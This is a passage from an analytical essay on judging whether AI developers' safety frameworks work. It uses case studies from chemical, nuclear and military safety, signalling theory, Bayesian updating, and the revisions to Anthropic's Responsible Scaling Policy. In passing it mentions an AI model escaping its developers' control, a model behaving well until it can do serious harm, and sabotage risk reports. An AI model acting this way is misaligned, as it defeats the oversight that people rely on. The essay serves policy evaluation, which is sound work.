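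The accident result is less informative than the emissions result, because accidents are rare enough that a real improvement could go unnoticed. One likely reason for the emissions result is that a plant can show an auditor that it follows its waste procedure and still produce as much waste as before. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat later showed that it also matters who chooses and pays the auditor.

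ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard, raises the same problem. A certified company must have a system for setting environmental goals, assigning responsibility and reviewing progress, but the standard sets no limit on how much it may pollute. Some of the evidence is encouraging. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), examined about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations.

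Other researchers have distinguished holding the certificate from using the system. *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) studied nine certified organisations from the inside and described much of what they did as ceremony meant to show conformity. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that certified facilities varied in how thoroughly they implemented the standard, and that the thorough ones had better environmental performance. Studies of the standard may disagree because they average across both groups. A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell which kind of company it is dealing with.

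*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep this commitment if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were the least likely to follow through.

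This complicates King and Lenox's conclusion from Responsible Care that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Short and Toffel's results also support having a strong regulator, but one that monitors all companies. A company that signs up only because it is threatened may do just enough to end the threat.

### The Nimrod safety case

Safety cases are evidence-based arguments about risk, used in aviation, nuclear power and defence. British defence has long used them, but one of its safety cases failed completely.

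The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. Hot pipes ran through a part of the fuselage where leaking fuel could collect, and that part had no automatic fire extinguisher. On 2 September 2006, after Nimrod XV230 had refuelled in the air over Afghanistan, fuel reached a hot pipe and caught fire. The crew could not get to the fire, and all 14 people on board died.

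A year and a half earlier, three organisations had finished a safety case meant to find this kind of danger. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave (quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*).

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and the hazard that destroyed XV230 had both labels. Haddon-Cave found that at the 2004 handover meetings, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The Ministry of Defence team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project, failed to read BAE's reports carefully, signed off the work, and later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable".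 QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed it off too, without having read any of the reports.

A document can therefore pass through a manufacturer, a customer and an independent adviser without anyone thinking hard about its contents, and each could assume that one of the others had. Haddon-Cave traced this carelessness to a belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already knew. They didn't change their minds when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while work on the safety case was still going on.

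The aircrew and engineers who worked with the aircraft every day might have. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. Inquiries always have the benefit of hindsight, but this hazard was already on BAE's list and needed only a proper assessment. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepts full responsibility for failings in how the company applied its own procedures, and apologises for them.

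Many other military safety cases had similar faults. Consultants wrote very long ones, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked how a safety case had been produced, but not whether its argument was any good. These faults also occurred outside the military. At the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

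A more basic fault was that the authors set out to show that an aircraft was safe, when they should have looked for reasons it might not be. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming the documents "Risk Cases" for this reason. But he wanted to keep them, and still called them invaluable in 2017. He wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write short ones themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a later British manual, has a chapter on the pitfalls of safety cases that uses the Nimrod's as an example.

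That remedy is only partly available to AI developers. They already write their own safety reports, so they don't leave the thinking to a contractor, as happened with the Nimrod. But aircrew know their aircraft well and could die if it catches fire, whereas the people who know an advanced AI model best are its developers, and most of the people it might harm work elsewhere.

### Plans for disasters nobody can handle

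The engineers on the Nimrod could have fixed the fault if they had taken it seriously. But some plans deal with disasters that nobody knows how to handle. The sociologist Lee Clarke calls these plans "fantasy documents".

Clarke came up with the phrase after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. In the public library of Valdez, the town at the end of the Alaskan oil pipeline, he found a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry had spill plans and claimed it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons. *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* gives the planners' figures for a smaller spill of 4,000 barrels.

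| What would happen to the oil | Barrels |
|---|---|
| Evaporates or weathers away | 400 |
| Collected at sea by skimmers | 1,000 |
| Dispersed | 1,000 |
| Recovered from the shore | 1,500 |
| Never recovered | 100 |

The planners expected to pick up 2,500 of the 4,000 barrels, or about 63 per cent. Clarke would count recovering 20 per cent as a success, and wrote in 2010 that nobody had ever managed it on open water. The planners had applied assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can work, to large spills at sea. The equipment wasn't ready either. During fieldwork in Alaska a few months after the accident, Clarke learned that some of the aircraft and chemicals for dispersing the oil had been as far away as Arizona.

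Before its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, BP had an oil spill response plan that included protecting walruses, which don't live in the Gulf. The plan also listed a marine biologist who had been dead for years as an emergency contact. Other oil companies' plans contained similar mistakes because their writers had copied passages from older plans for the Arctic.

Planners who face a disaster without precedent tend to borrow from plans for one they understand. In a review of Clarke's book on the subject, Guillén (2001) describes how electricity companies based their plans for nuclear accidents on their plans for storms. Storms are frequent and the companies handle them well, so the borrowed plan looked competent and made an unknown danger seem an acceptable risk. A developer might make the same mistake by planning for an AI model that escapes its control as if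 it were an ordinary computer break-in. Some of the steps would carry over, but nobody has practised on a model that is actively working against them, the way security staff have practised on thousands of break-ins.

People can write fantasy documents without being cynical. In Clarke's account, these documents result from conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, protest groups and the press, in which everyone demands a plan and nobody is in a position to admit that no good one exists. Officials in Alaska and the Gulf approved the oil companies' plans without requiring realistic tests of the equipment. A company can therefore produce a fantasy document to meet a legal requirement as easily as it can for public relations.

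Guillén's main criticism is that Clarke never settles how much harm these documents do. In parts of the book they seem to change nothing, but towards the end they make organisations less watchful and less willing to learn. Guillén suspects that they do this harm, and the Nimrod is some evidence for it, since signing off the safety case ended the best chance of finding the fault. Clarke also describes realistic plans that did reduce the damage from disasters. To judge whether a plan is realistic, a reader can check what its numbers are based on and whether anyone has rehearsed it under conditions like those it is meant for.

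### Nuclear plants that inspected one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, visit each plant, watch people at work and grade what they find. INPO doesn't publish the grades but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its grade.

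Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail, judged that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox use his work to explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care. INPO involved fewer companies, so each could monitor the others. Government regulation also limited competition between them, so a company could spend heavily on safety without losing customers to a cheaper rival.

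INPO could also call on a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the Commission its assessment of a company, and the Commission then carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". INPO seldom had to call on it, but every plant manager knew that it could.

The companies' fortunes were also tied unusually closely. Another meltdown could have turned the public and Congress against every reactor in the country. American law also requires the owners of all the other reactors to help pay if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers.

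The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's failure. All the nuclear operators joined, so there is no group of non-members to compare them with. The regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which may explain some of the improvement. Serious accidents were too rare to compare their numbers before and after. But emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation doses were common enough for INPO to track, and both fell a great deal over the next two decades.

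### What carries over to AI

The chemical and nuclear programmes differed in so many ways that nobody can say which difference mattered most. King and Lenox's best guess is that self-regulation needs sanctions imposed by independent, well-informed outsiders. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, King adds that the better programmes judge compliance clearly and impartially, and give members a forum for changing rules that don't work.

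Outside inspection does not seem to be enough on its own. Responsible Care had it from 2005 without any visible effect on emissions, and the outside adviser on the Nimrod signed without reading. INPO's inspectors had run plants themselves, watched the work being done, and could turn to a regulator with the power to act on what they found. An outside review of an AI company's safety report is worth more if the reviewers can run their own tests on the model and a bad result goes to somebody who can delay the launch.

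The AI industry resembles the nuclear industry in some ways. The dozen companies with safety frameworks are few enough to watch one another, and a catastrophe at one would probably bring strict regulation for all. But AI companies compete fiercely, and a developer that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers within weeks. Competition law also often restricts agreements between companies to punish whoever breaks the rules, as it did in the chemical industry.

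Misuse of an AI model would also harm its developer less directly than a meltdown harms a reactor's owner. A meltdown destroys the reactor, so even a selfish owner wants to prevent one. If somebody used an AI model to make a weapon, the developer would face lawsuits and public anger, but the model would still work. AI developers are therefore closer to the chemical companies, whose pollution hurt them mainly by damaging their reputation. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect an industry's reputation by influencing public opinion without fixing the underlying problem.

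The greatest difficulty is that nobody can measure how much AI safety frameworks reduce the risk of catastrophe. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care because factories emit chemicals every year and the law made them report the amounts. They ignored accidents, which were too rare to be much use in judging a company. AI catastrophes would be rarer still. Suppose that each of twelve companies has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that good safety frameworks would cut this to 0.5 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 30 per cent with useless frameworks (0.99 multiplied by itself 120 times) and about 55 per cent with good ones. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be only slight evidence that the frameworks had worked, even if they had halved the risk.

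Developers and regulators can get part of the evidence they need by tracking smaller events, as INPO did with emergency shutdowns. They could count how often attackers get past a misuse filter, or how often a model in ordinary use does something its developer had forbidden. These counts would be most useful for assessing dangers that grow out of everyday failures, and less useful for assessing a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm.

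All of these industries also learned from disasters. Chemical companies created Responsible Care after Bhopal, nuclear operators founded INPO after Three Mile Island, and Britain reformed its safety cases after a disaster killed 14 people. In each case, the industry and everyone around it were still able to do better afterwards, which might not be true after the worst outcomes that AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

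## How to weigh evidence that a safety institution works

Nobody can measure how much a safety framework reduces the risk of catastrophe, so anyone judging one has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a delayed launch, a test result or a budget. The three hypotheses to weigh are that the institution works, that its people are sincere but unable to do the job, and that it is only signalling.

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999), by the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer, proposes a way to avoid picking a favourite hypothesis and then collecting facts that fit it. Analysts make a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes between the hypotheses. A fact that fits all of them equally well doesn't help analysts choose, however impressive it looks. A ninety-page safety report is often such a fact, because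 any of the three institutions could publish one.

### What makes a signal hard to fake

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied an employer who can't tell before hiring which applicants are good workers. In his main example, a good worker is worth 2 to the employer and a weak worker is worth 1. Education makes neither more productive, but each unit costs a weak worker 1 and a good worker 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money.

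Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A good worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than the 1 paid to those who don't. A weak worker who studied would end up with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so weak workers don't study. The employer can therefore tell them apart by their diplomas. If the requirement were only 0.8 units, a weak worker who studied would end up with 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. Everyone would then study, and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma.

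A useful signal therefore has to be less of a burden for those who have the hidden quality, and enough of a burden to deter those who lack it. A published safety framework fails on both counts, since an insincere company can write one as easily as a sincere company can. A delayed launch is a better signal. Both companies would lose the same sales, but the sincere one values the lower risk of harming people, so it loses less overall.

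Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied similar reasoning to governments that want rivals to believe their threats. Leaders can tie their own hands, for example by making a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon, or sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. But he acknowledges that the reasoning that rules out bluffing doesn't seem to apply in every real case.

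### Four kinds of costly signal

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ in when the signaller incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the signaller does later. Combining these two differences gives four kinds. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied all four to AI in a policy brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The examples in the table involve an imaginary developer, Northfield.

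| Kind of cost | When Northfield pays | Does the cost depend on its later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its promise | Customers can reclaim a year's fees if Northfield releases a model without an outside test |
| Sunk | Now | No | Northfield spends $40 million on a biology testing laboratory that it couldn't resell |
| Instalment | Later | No | Northfield signs a five-year contract for outside monitoring that it can't cancel |
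| Reducible | Now | Yes, it can recover the cost by keeping its promise | Northfield deposits $100 million with a third party, and gets it back after two years if an auditor finds that it followed its framework |

A promise binds a company only as strongly as the penalty for breaking it. Northfield's refund clause carries a financial penalty, but most public promises rely on embarrassment. Quek cites a historian's study of a dozen crises between great powers, which found little evidence that fear of embarrassment played a crucial role in any of them.

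Sunk and instalment costs have a different weakness. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could reassure rivals that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that spending money up front would not work, because an aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm while it builds the technology, and so would spend the same amount. An AI company might likewise build a safety laboratory to stave off expensive regulation.

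Reducible costs avoid this problem if they are large enough, because the company loses the money only if it misbehaves. They can also work by making a promise cheaper to keep. If Northfield pays for spare capacity so that customers can stay on its old model, it will lose fewer sales if it delays the new one. Quek gives the everyday example of a person who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed their bags.

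Quek also tested which costs people find persuasive. He gave 1,707 American adults a story about one country threatening another over territory, and varied the cost of the threat on a scale from 0 to 10. With sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, the threat was more credible than a free one at a cost of 10 but not at 2. With reducible costs, it was more credible even at 2. The experiment measured what the public believes about a fictional threat, so it doesn't establish which signals deserve to be believed.

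### Willing but perhaps not able

Spence noted that a signal can track one kind of ability but not another. A degree may help an employer pick good accountants but not good salespeople. Similarly, a costly safety measure is much stronger evidence of what a company wants than of what it can do.

Suppose Northfield delays its model Alder by six weeks, losing $30 million in sales, to give it more multiple-choice biology tests. An outsider has good reason to think that Northfield takes the danger seriously. But neither the outsider nor Northfield knows any more about whether Alder could help someone make a weapon. To learn whether Northfield can prevent misuse, an outsider needs a test that Northfield can't pass through good intentions alone, such as a determined attack on Alder's misuse filter.

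A signal of a company's intentions can also go out of date. Patell and Guest point out that the people in charge may be replaced or change their minds, or the stakes may grow until the old sacrifice looks trivial. A company that gave up $30 million for safety this year might not give up $3 billion in three years.

### Updating on three hypotheses

Bayes' rule is a way to combine evidence of different strengths. Call the hypotheses W (the institution works), U (its people are sincere but unable) and S (it is only signalling), and call the new evidence E. The probability that the institution works, given the evidence, is:

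P(W given E) = P(E given W) × P(W) ÷ (P(E given W) × P(W) + P(E given U) × P(U) + P(E given S) × P(S))

P(W) is the probability that the institution works, before seeing the evidence. P(E given W), called a likelihood, is the chance of seeing this evidence if the institution works. The rule for U and S has the same form.

The numbers below are illustrative. They begin with each hypothesis at one third, and then add three pieces of evidence about an imaginary company.

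| Evidence | Likelihood if it works | Likelihood if sincere but unable | Likelihood if only signalling | Probabilities afterwards (W, U, S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| It publishes a framework | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| It pauses a launch at real cost | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 45%, 45%, 9% |
| It passes an independent stress test | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 74%, 21%, 4% |

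Seeing that a company has published a framework doesn't change the probability that it is any one of the three kinds, because all three are equally likely to publish one. The result would be the same if every likelihood were 0.2, since only the ratios between them matter.

A sincere company is five times as likely to pause as one that is only signalling. If the odds that a company works, is sincere but unable, or is only signalling start at 1:1:1, the pause changes them to 5:5:1. The chance of signalling falls to 9 per cent, but the pause doesn't help distinguish a company that works from one that is sincere but unable. The stress test does, and it multiplies the odds by 7:2:2 to give 35:10:2. The chance that the company works is then 35 ÷ 47, or about 74 per cent.

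If the company had failed the test, the likelihoods would have been 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8, giving probabilities of about 24 per cent that it works, 63 per cent that it is sincere but unable, and 13 per cent that it is only signalling. A failed test after the pause is therefore mainly a reason to think the company needs better methods. Without the pause, the company would be equally likely to be sincere but unable or only signalling after a failed test, at about 42 per cent each.

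Heuer's chapter on *Improving Intelligence Analysis* recommends checking how far a conclusion depends on its assumptions. A sceptic might start with only a 10 per cent chance that the company works, 30 per cent that it is sincere but unable and 60 per cent that it is only signalling. The same pause and passed test would move those figures to about 45, 39 and 16 per cent. The sceptic and the neutral observer would still disagree, but both would have moved a long way in the same direction. The likelihoods are guesses too, and writing them down is useful mainly because someone else can then object to a particular one.

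### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation assumes that, under any one hypothesis, learning about the pause doesn't change the chance of passing the test. Real pieces of evidence are often not independent in this way.

If a second team runs a stress test independent of the first and the company passes again, the odds become 245:20:4, and the probability that the company's safeguards work rises from 74 to 91 per cent. But if the second team reused the first team's prompts, a company that passed once would almost certainly pass again whether or not its safeguards work, so the probability should stay close to 74 per cent.

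An observer can avoid this mistake by asking how likely the new evidence is under each hypothesis, given the evidence already counted. With the reused prompts, the likelihoods might be 0.95, 0.8 and 0.8, which would raise the probability only to about 78 per cent. The pause and the first test could also be connected. If the company spent the pause practising for a test whose contents it knew, even a weak company would probably pass, so the 0.2 in the table would be far too low.

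In experiments reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that many people double-count connected information, so their beliefs swing too far when a story is repeated. People can easily make the same mistake when judging AI safety. A company may describe its precautions in a safety report, repeat the description in answers to a survey, and then receive a good grade from an organisation that relied on the survey. A reader may count these as three favourable sources, although they all rest on the company's own account.

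### Observations that separate the hypotheses

Five observations are especially useful because each is much more likely under one hypothesis than another. A bad result on any of them also has an innocent explanation, which an observer should rule out before treating the result as evidence of pretence.

The most telling evidence is a decision that went against the company's commercial interest, such as holding back a finished model because of a bad test result. A company that only wants to look safe would rarely do this. Anthropic's choice not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public in April 2026, which the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts, may be an example. A company may have made no such decision for innocent reasons. Its tests may never have found anything serious, or its engineers may fix problems long before a launch date exists. A company may also blame safety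 for a delay that it needed anyway to fix bugs or find enough computing power. Records of when the test result arrived and when the launch plan changed would help to show whether safety was the real reason.

Staff who look hard for faults in a complicated system usually find some, so a working safety institution should have a history of failures that it discovered itself. A company that is only signalling concern for safety has little reason to look. A clean record is therefore a mild warning, although the company may have kept faults quiet so that attackers couldn't use them, or its team may be too new to have found many. Companies can also report trivial faults to seem candid, so a report is more convincing if the fault was embarrassing, and if the company changed something because of it.

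Surprise tests are the best evidence of ability. A company can prepare for an announced inspection, but it has to be ready all the time for an outsider who may attack its misuse filter on any day, with methods it hasn't seen. Failing such a test isn't always damning, because the tester may have used a technique that no real attacker knows yet, or beaten one layer of protection when several others would have stopped a real attack. The tester should also publish the number of attempts, since one success in ten thousand is weaker evidence of a flaw than one in three.

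An organisation's spending and staffing show what it gives up for safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. But this finding covers the whole field, so it can't be used to compare companies. A small safety budget may also understate a company's safety work, because engineers throughout the company may do work that the accounts don't label as safety.

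A large budget is also hard to interpret, because safety work may be profitable. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms invest in safety to avoid penalties and damage to their reputation from toxic output or bad advice, so even a purely selfish firm would spend something. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that a company can't charge more for having safety teams or for hiring people to attack its own models, which would make that spending a real sacrifice. The two papers can both be right about different kinds of work. Customers quickly notice a rude chatbot, but they may never know whether a company has studied how its model could deceive its developers. Spending on deception research is therefore better evidence of sincerity, although it doesn't show that the research is good.

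The last observation is that a company revises a rule just before the rule would have constrained it. Suppose Northfield's framework says that a score above 75 on a biology test must delay a launch. Its model Alder scores 81, and a week later Northfield raises the limit to 85. A company that is only signalling a commitment to safety has an obvious motive to do this. But people often discover that a rule is badly written only when they first have to apply it, so honest revisions will also tend to come at this point.

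A sincere company may also want to keep its options open. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments avoid binding commitments, even when they take the threat seriously, because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. An AI company might similarly fear that a rigid rule will force it to shelve a harmless model. To tell honest revisions from convenient ones, an observer can check whether the company published its reasons, whether the new rule is as demanding as the old one, and whether the company ever makes a rule stricter when that is inconvenient. Applying the old rule to the current model and the new rule only to later ones is also reassuring.

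### What a quiet year is worth

As the example of the twelve companies showed, even a decade without a catastrophe would be only slight evidence that safety frameworks had worked. One year without a catastrophe at a single company is far weaker evidence. Suppose a company has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year if its safety institution works, and a 2 per cent chance under either of the other hypotheses. If each hypothesis starts at one third, a year without a catastrophe raises the probability that the institution works from 33.3 to 33.6 per cent. Ten such years raise it only to about 36 per cent.

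A single catastrophe would be stronger evidence, lowering the same probability from 33 to 20 per cent. It would still be far from proof, because even a good institution would sometimes be unlucky.

People are also bad at reasoning about missing information. In the experiments in *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) gave people systematically selected information. Some corrected for what was missing, but many formed their beliefs as if nothing were missing. An observer of AI companies could easily make the same mistake with incident reports. A company with three reported incidents may be more dangerous than a company with none, or it may be the only one of the two that looks for incidents and reports them.

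A period without incidents is stronger evidence that safeguards work if we know that something tested them. If a company can show that skilled attackers made 500 serious attempts to get past its filter in a single month and all of them failed, that is good evidence that the filter works. Two years without a breach would be almost no evidence if nobody had tried to get past it.

### What happens once people know the indicators

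If observers reward companies for the right indicators, companies will try to produce them. Goodhart's law is often put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists the law among its key terms and describes companies that optimise for a compliance metric and lose sight of the outcome it was meant to measure.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimize for it. This could happen if a government graded AI companies by the number of faults they find in their own models.

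- **Regressional:** the measure was never a perfect guide. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall people who play badly, and the government will give some high grades to companies that merely had a lot of faults to find.
- **Extremal:** the link between measure and goal breaks down at extreme values. A company that reports 20 faults may well be more careful than one that reports 5, but a company that reports 5,000 is probably counting spelling mistakes.
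- **Causal:** raising the measure doesn't bring about the goal. Careful companies report more faults because their staff search well, and a company that orders its staff to report more won't make them search any better.
- **Adversarial:** someone deliberately exploits the measure, for example by leaving easy faults in a model in order to find them later.

Gaming an indicator can make it useless or cause harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call these the weak and strong forms of the law. They prove that the form depends on how often the measure differs from the goal by a very large amount. If such gaps are fairly common, pushing the measure higher can make the true outcome worse. At an AI company, this could happen if the safety team spent so long collecting trivial faults that it missed a serious one.

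Companies can also game the five observations above. A company could announce a launch date it never meant to keep, then postpone the launch and cite safety as the reason. Surprise tests are the hardest to game, as long as the testers keep changing their methods and don't publish them in advance. Observers can also combine several indicators that a company would have to fake in different ways.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how a signal's meaning changes over time as people respond to perverse incentives. In Bayesian terms, the likelihoods change. In the worked example, a company that was only signalling had a 0.1 chance of pausing a launch. If praise for pauses raised that chance to 0.3, the probability that a company that paused was only signalling would rise from 9 to 23 per cent.

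## Reading a company's framework to see whether it could stop anything

A reader can often tell from a framework's text whether following it would ever delay a model, though not whether the company will follow it. Under the stricter rule suggested for Northfield, for example, any score above 75 on a biology test delays the launch until a new filter passes its own test. Northfield could obey that rule and still launch on schedule with a score of 81 if another clause let the chief executive dismiss the test as unreliable, excused the company once a rival had released a similar model, or let the board raise the threshold to 85 on the morning of the launch.

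The questions in the table look for gaps of this kind. One bad answer can undo four good ones.

| Question | Wording that binds | Wording that leaves the company free |
|---|---|---|
| Is the threshold measurable? | "Scores above 75 on a named test, given by staff trying to get the highest score they can" | "Provides significant help" |
| Is the response specified? | "No release until the filter stops 99 of 100 attacks by outside testers" | "Appropriate safeguards" |
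| Who decides? | A committee that can refuse, and that doesn't answer to whoever wants the launch | The chief executive, after taking advice |
| What exceptions exist? | None, or one that needs outside approval | "Unless competitors fail to do the same" |
| Who can amend the text, and with what notice? | The board, 90 days ahead, and never for a model already in testing | The company, on the same day |

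Precise wording has drawbacks too. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. A rule tied to an outdated test may hold back a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. The table measures how firmly a company has committed to its rules, which may be bad ones.

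### Anthropic's promise to pause, and the footnote under it

As late as May 2025, Anthropic opened version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) by calling it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, which Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, includes filters against weapons content and protections against theft. The policy implied that Anthropic would pause if a model reached the next threshold before the next set of safeguards was ready.

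One weakness of this promise was that Anthropic had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it better understood more capable models. Nobody could therefore say what would have ended a pause at those levels.

The other weakness was an exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund trace its history. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic broadened it to allow lowering its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also put serious effort into persuading the US government to act. Since at least one rival was always likely to be less careful, the promise to pause was conditional from then on.

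Many people nevertheless read the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, partly accepts this criticism in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast".

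Anthropic had also loosened smaller rules before 2026. In 2024 it admitted finishing one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the extra days had produced better tests and a longer interval would prevent rushed ones. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below.

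The most awkward change took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4 would need ASL-3. The old text required protection against theft of the model by most insiders, excluding only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that people seeking weapons advice were more likely to trick the model into answering than to steal it, and that very few employees could steal it anyway. The argument is reasonable and Anthropic published it, but the company made it in the same month that the stricter rule would have started to apply.

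### What version 3.0 took out

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The main removals, as Williams and Freund list them, were these:

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | An implied promise to pause | No such promise |
| Safeguards for future models | Levels named for two steps ahead | One step ahead only |
| Security against theft by governments | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation to the whole industry |
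| AI that can do AI research | A threshold at automating an entry-level researcher's job, after which Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk enough | A much higher threshold, at doubling the pace of AI progress, and no duty to make that case |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |

Anthropic kept every safeguard it already had in place. What it gave up were promises about safeguards it would need later.

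On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and too subjective. Two weeks later, it dropped that threshold. This looks like a very clear example of a rule being changed just before it would constrain the company. In Anthropic's favour, it had disclosed the difficulty itself. It had also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which was part of what the old rule required, though it did not concede that the rule applied.

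### What it put in

Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. For chemical and biological weapons, it plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the more dangerous thresholds, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe won't become significantly more likely, but it doesn't commit to meeting that standard unless others do.

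Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers all its released models and some that only its staff use. An ordinary model report describes test results, but a Risk Report must also judge the overall danger and explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify it. Williams and Freund know of no other leading developer that gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

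The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals with dates. Anthropic states that these are not hard commitments, but it grades itself on them and tries not to weaken a goal just because it is about to miss it. It has met some of them. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways past its own weapons filters, using an internal method, at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding weaknesses. The deadline was January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have missed it, which makes it better evidence than a general statement of concern, though Anthropic judged the result itself.

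Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the new research threshold, and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The policy then gives a reviewer a nearly complete copy and lets them publish criticism, including of Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic can also ask for reviews voluntarily, on other terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, although it removed nothing.

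Four more versions followed in less than five months, with changes that both strengthened and weakened checks on the company. Version 3.1 made it explicit that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2 strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that helps choose its board. The Trust can now demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. In July, version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public Risk Report, but it no longer required that all staff with regular clearance see the complete report, only at least 200 people.

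### What version 3.4 could stop

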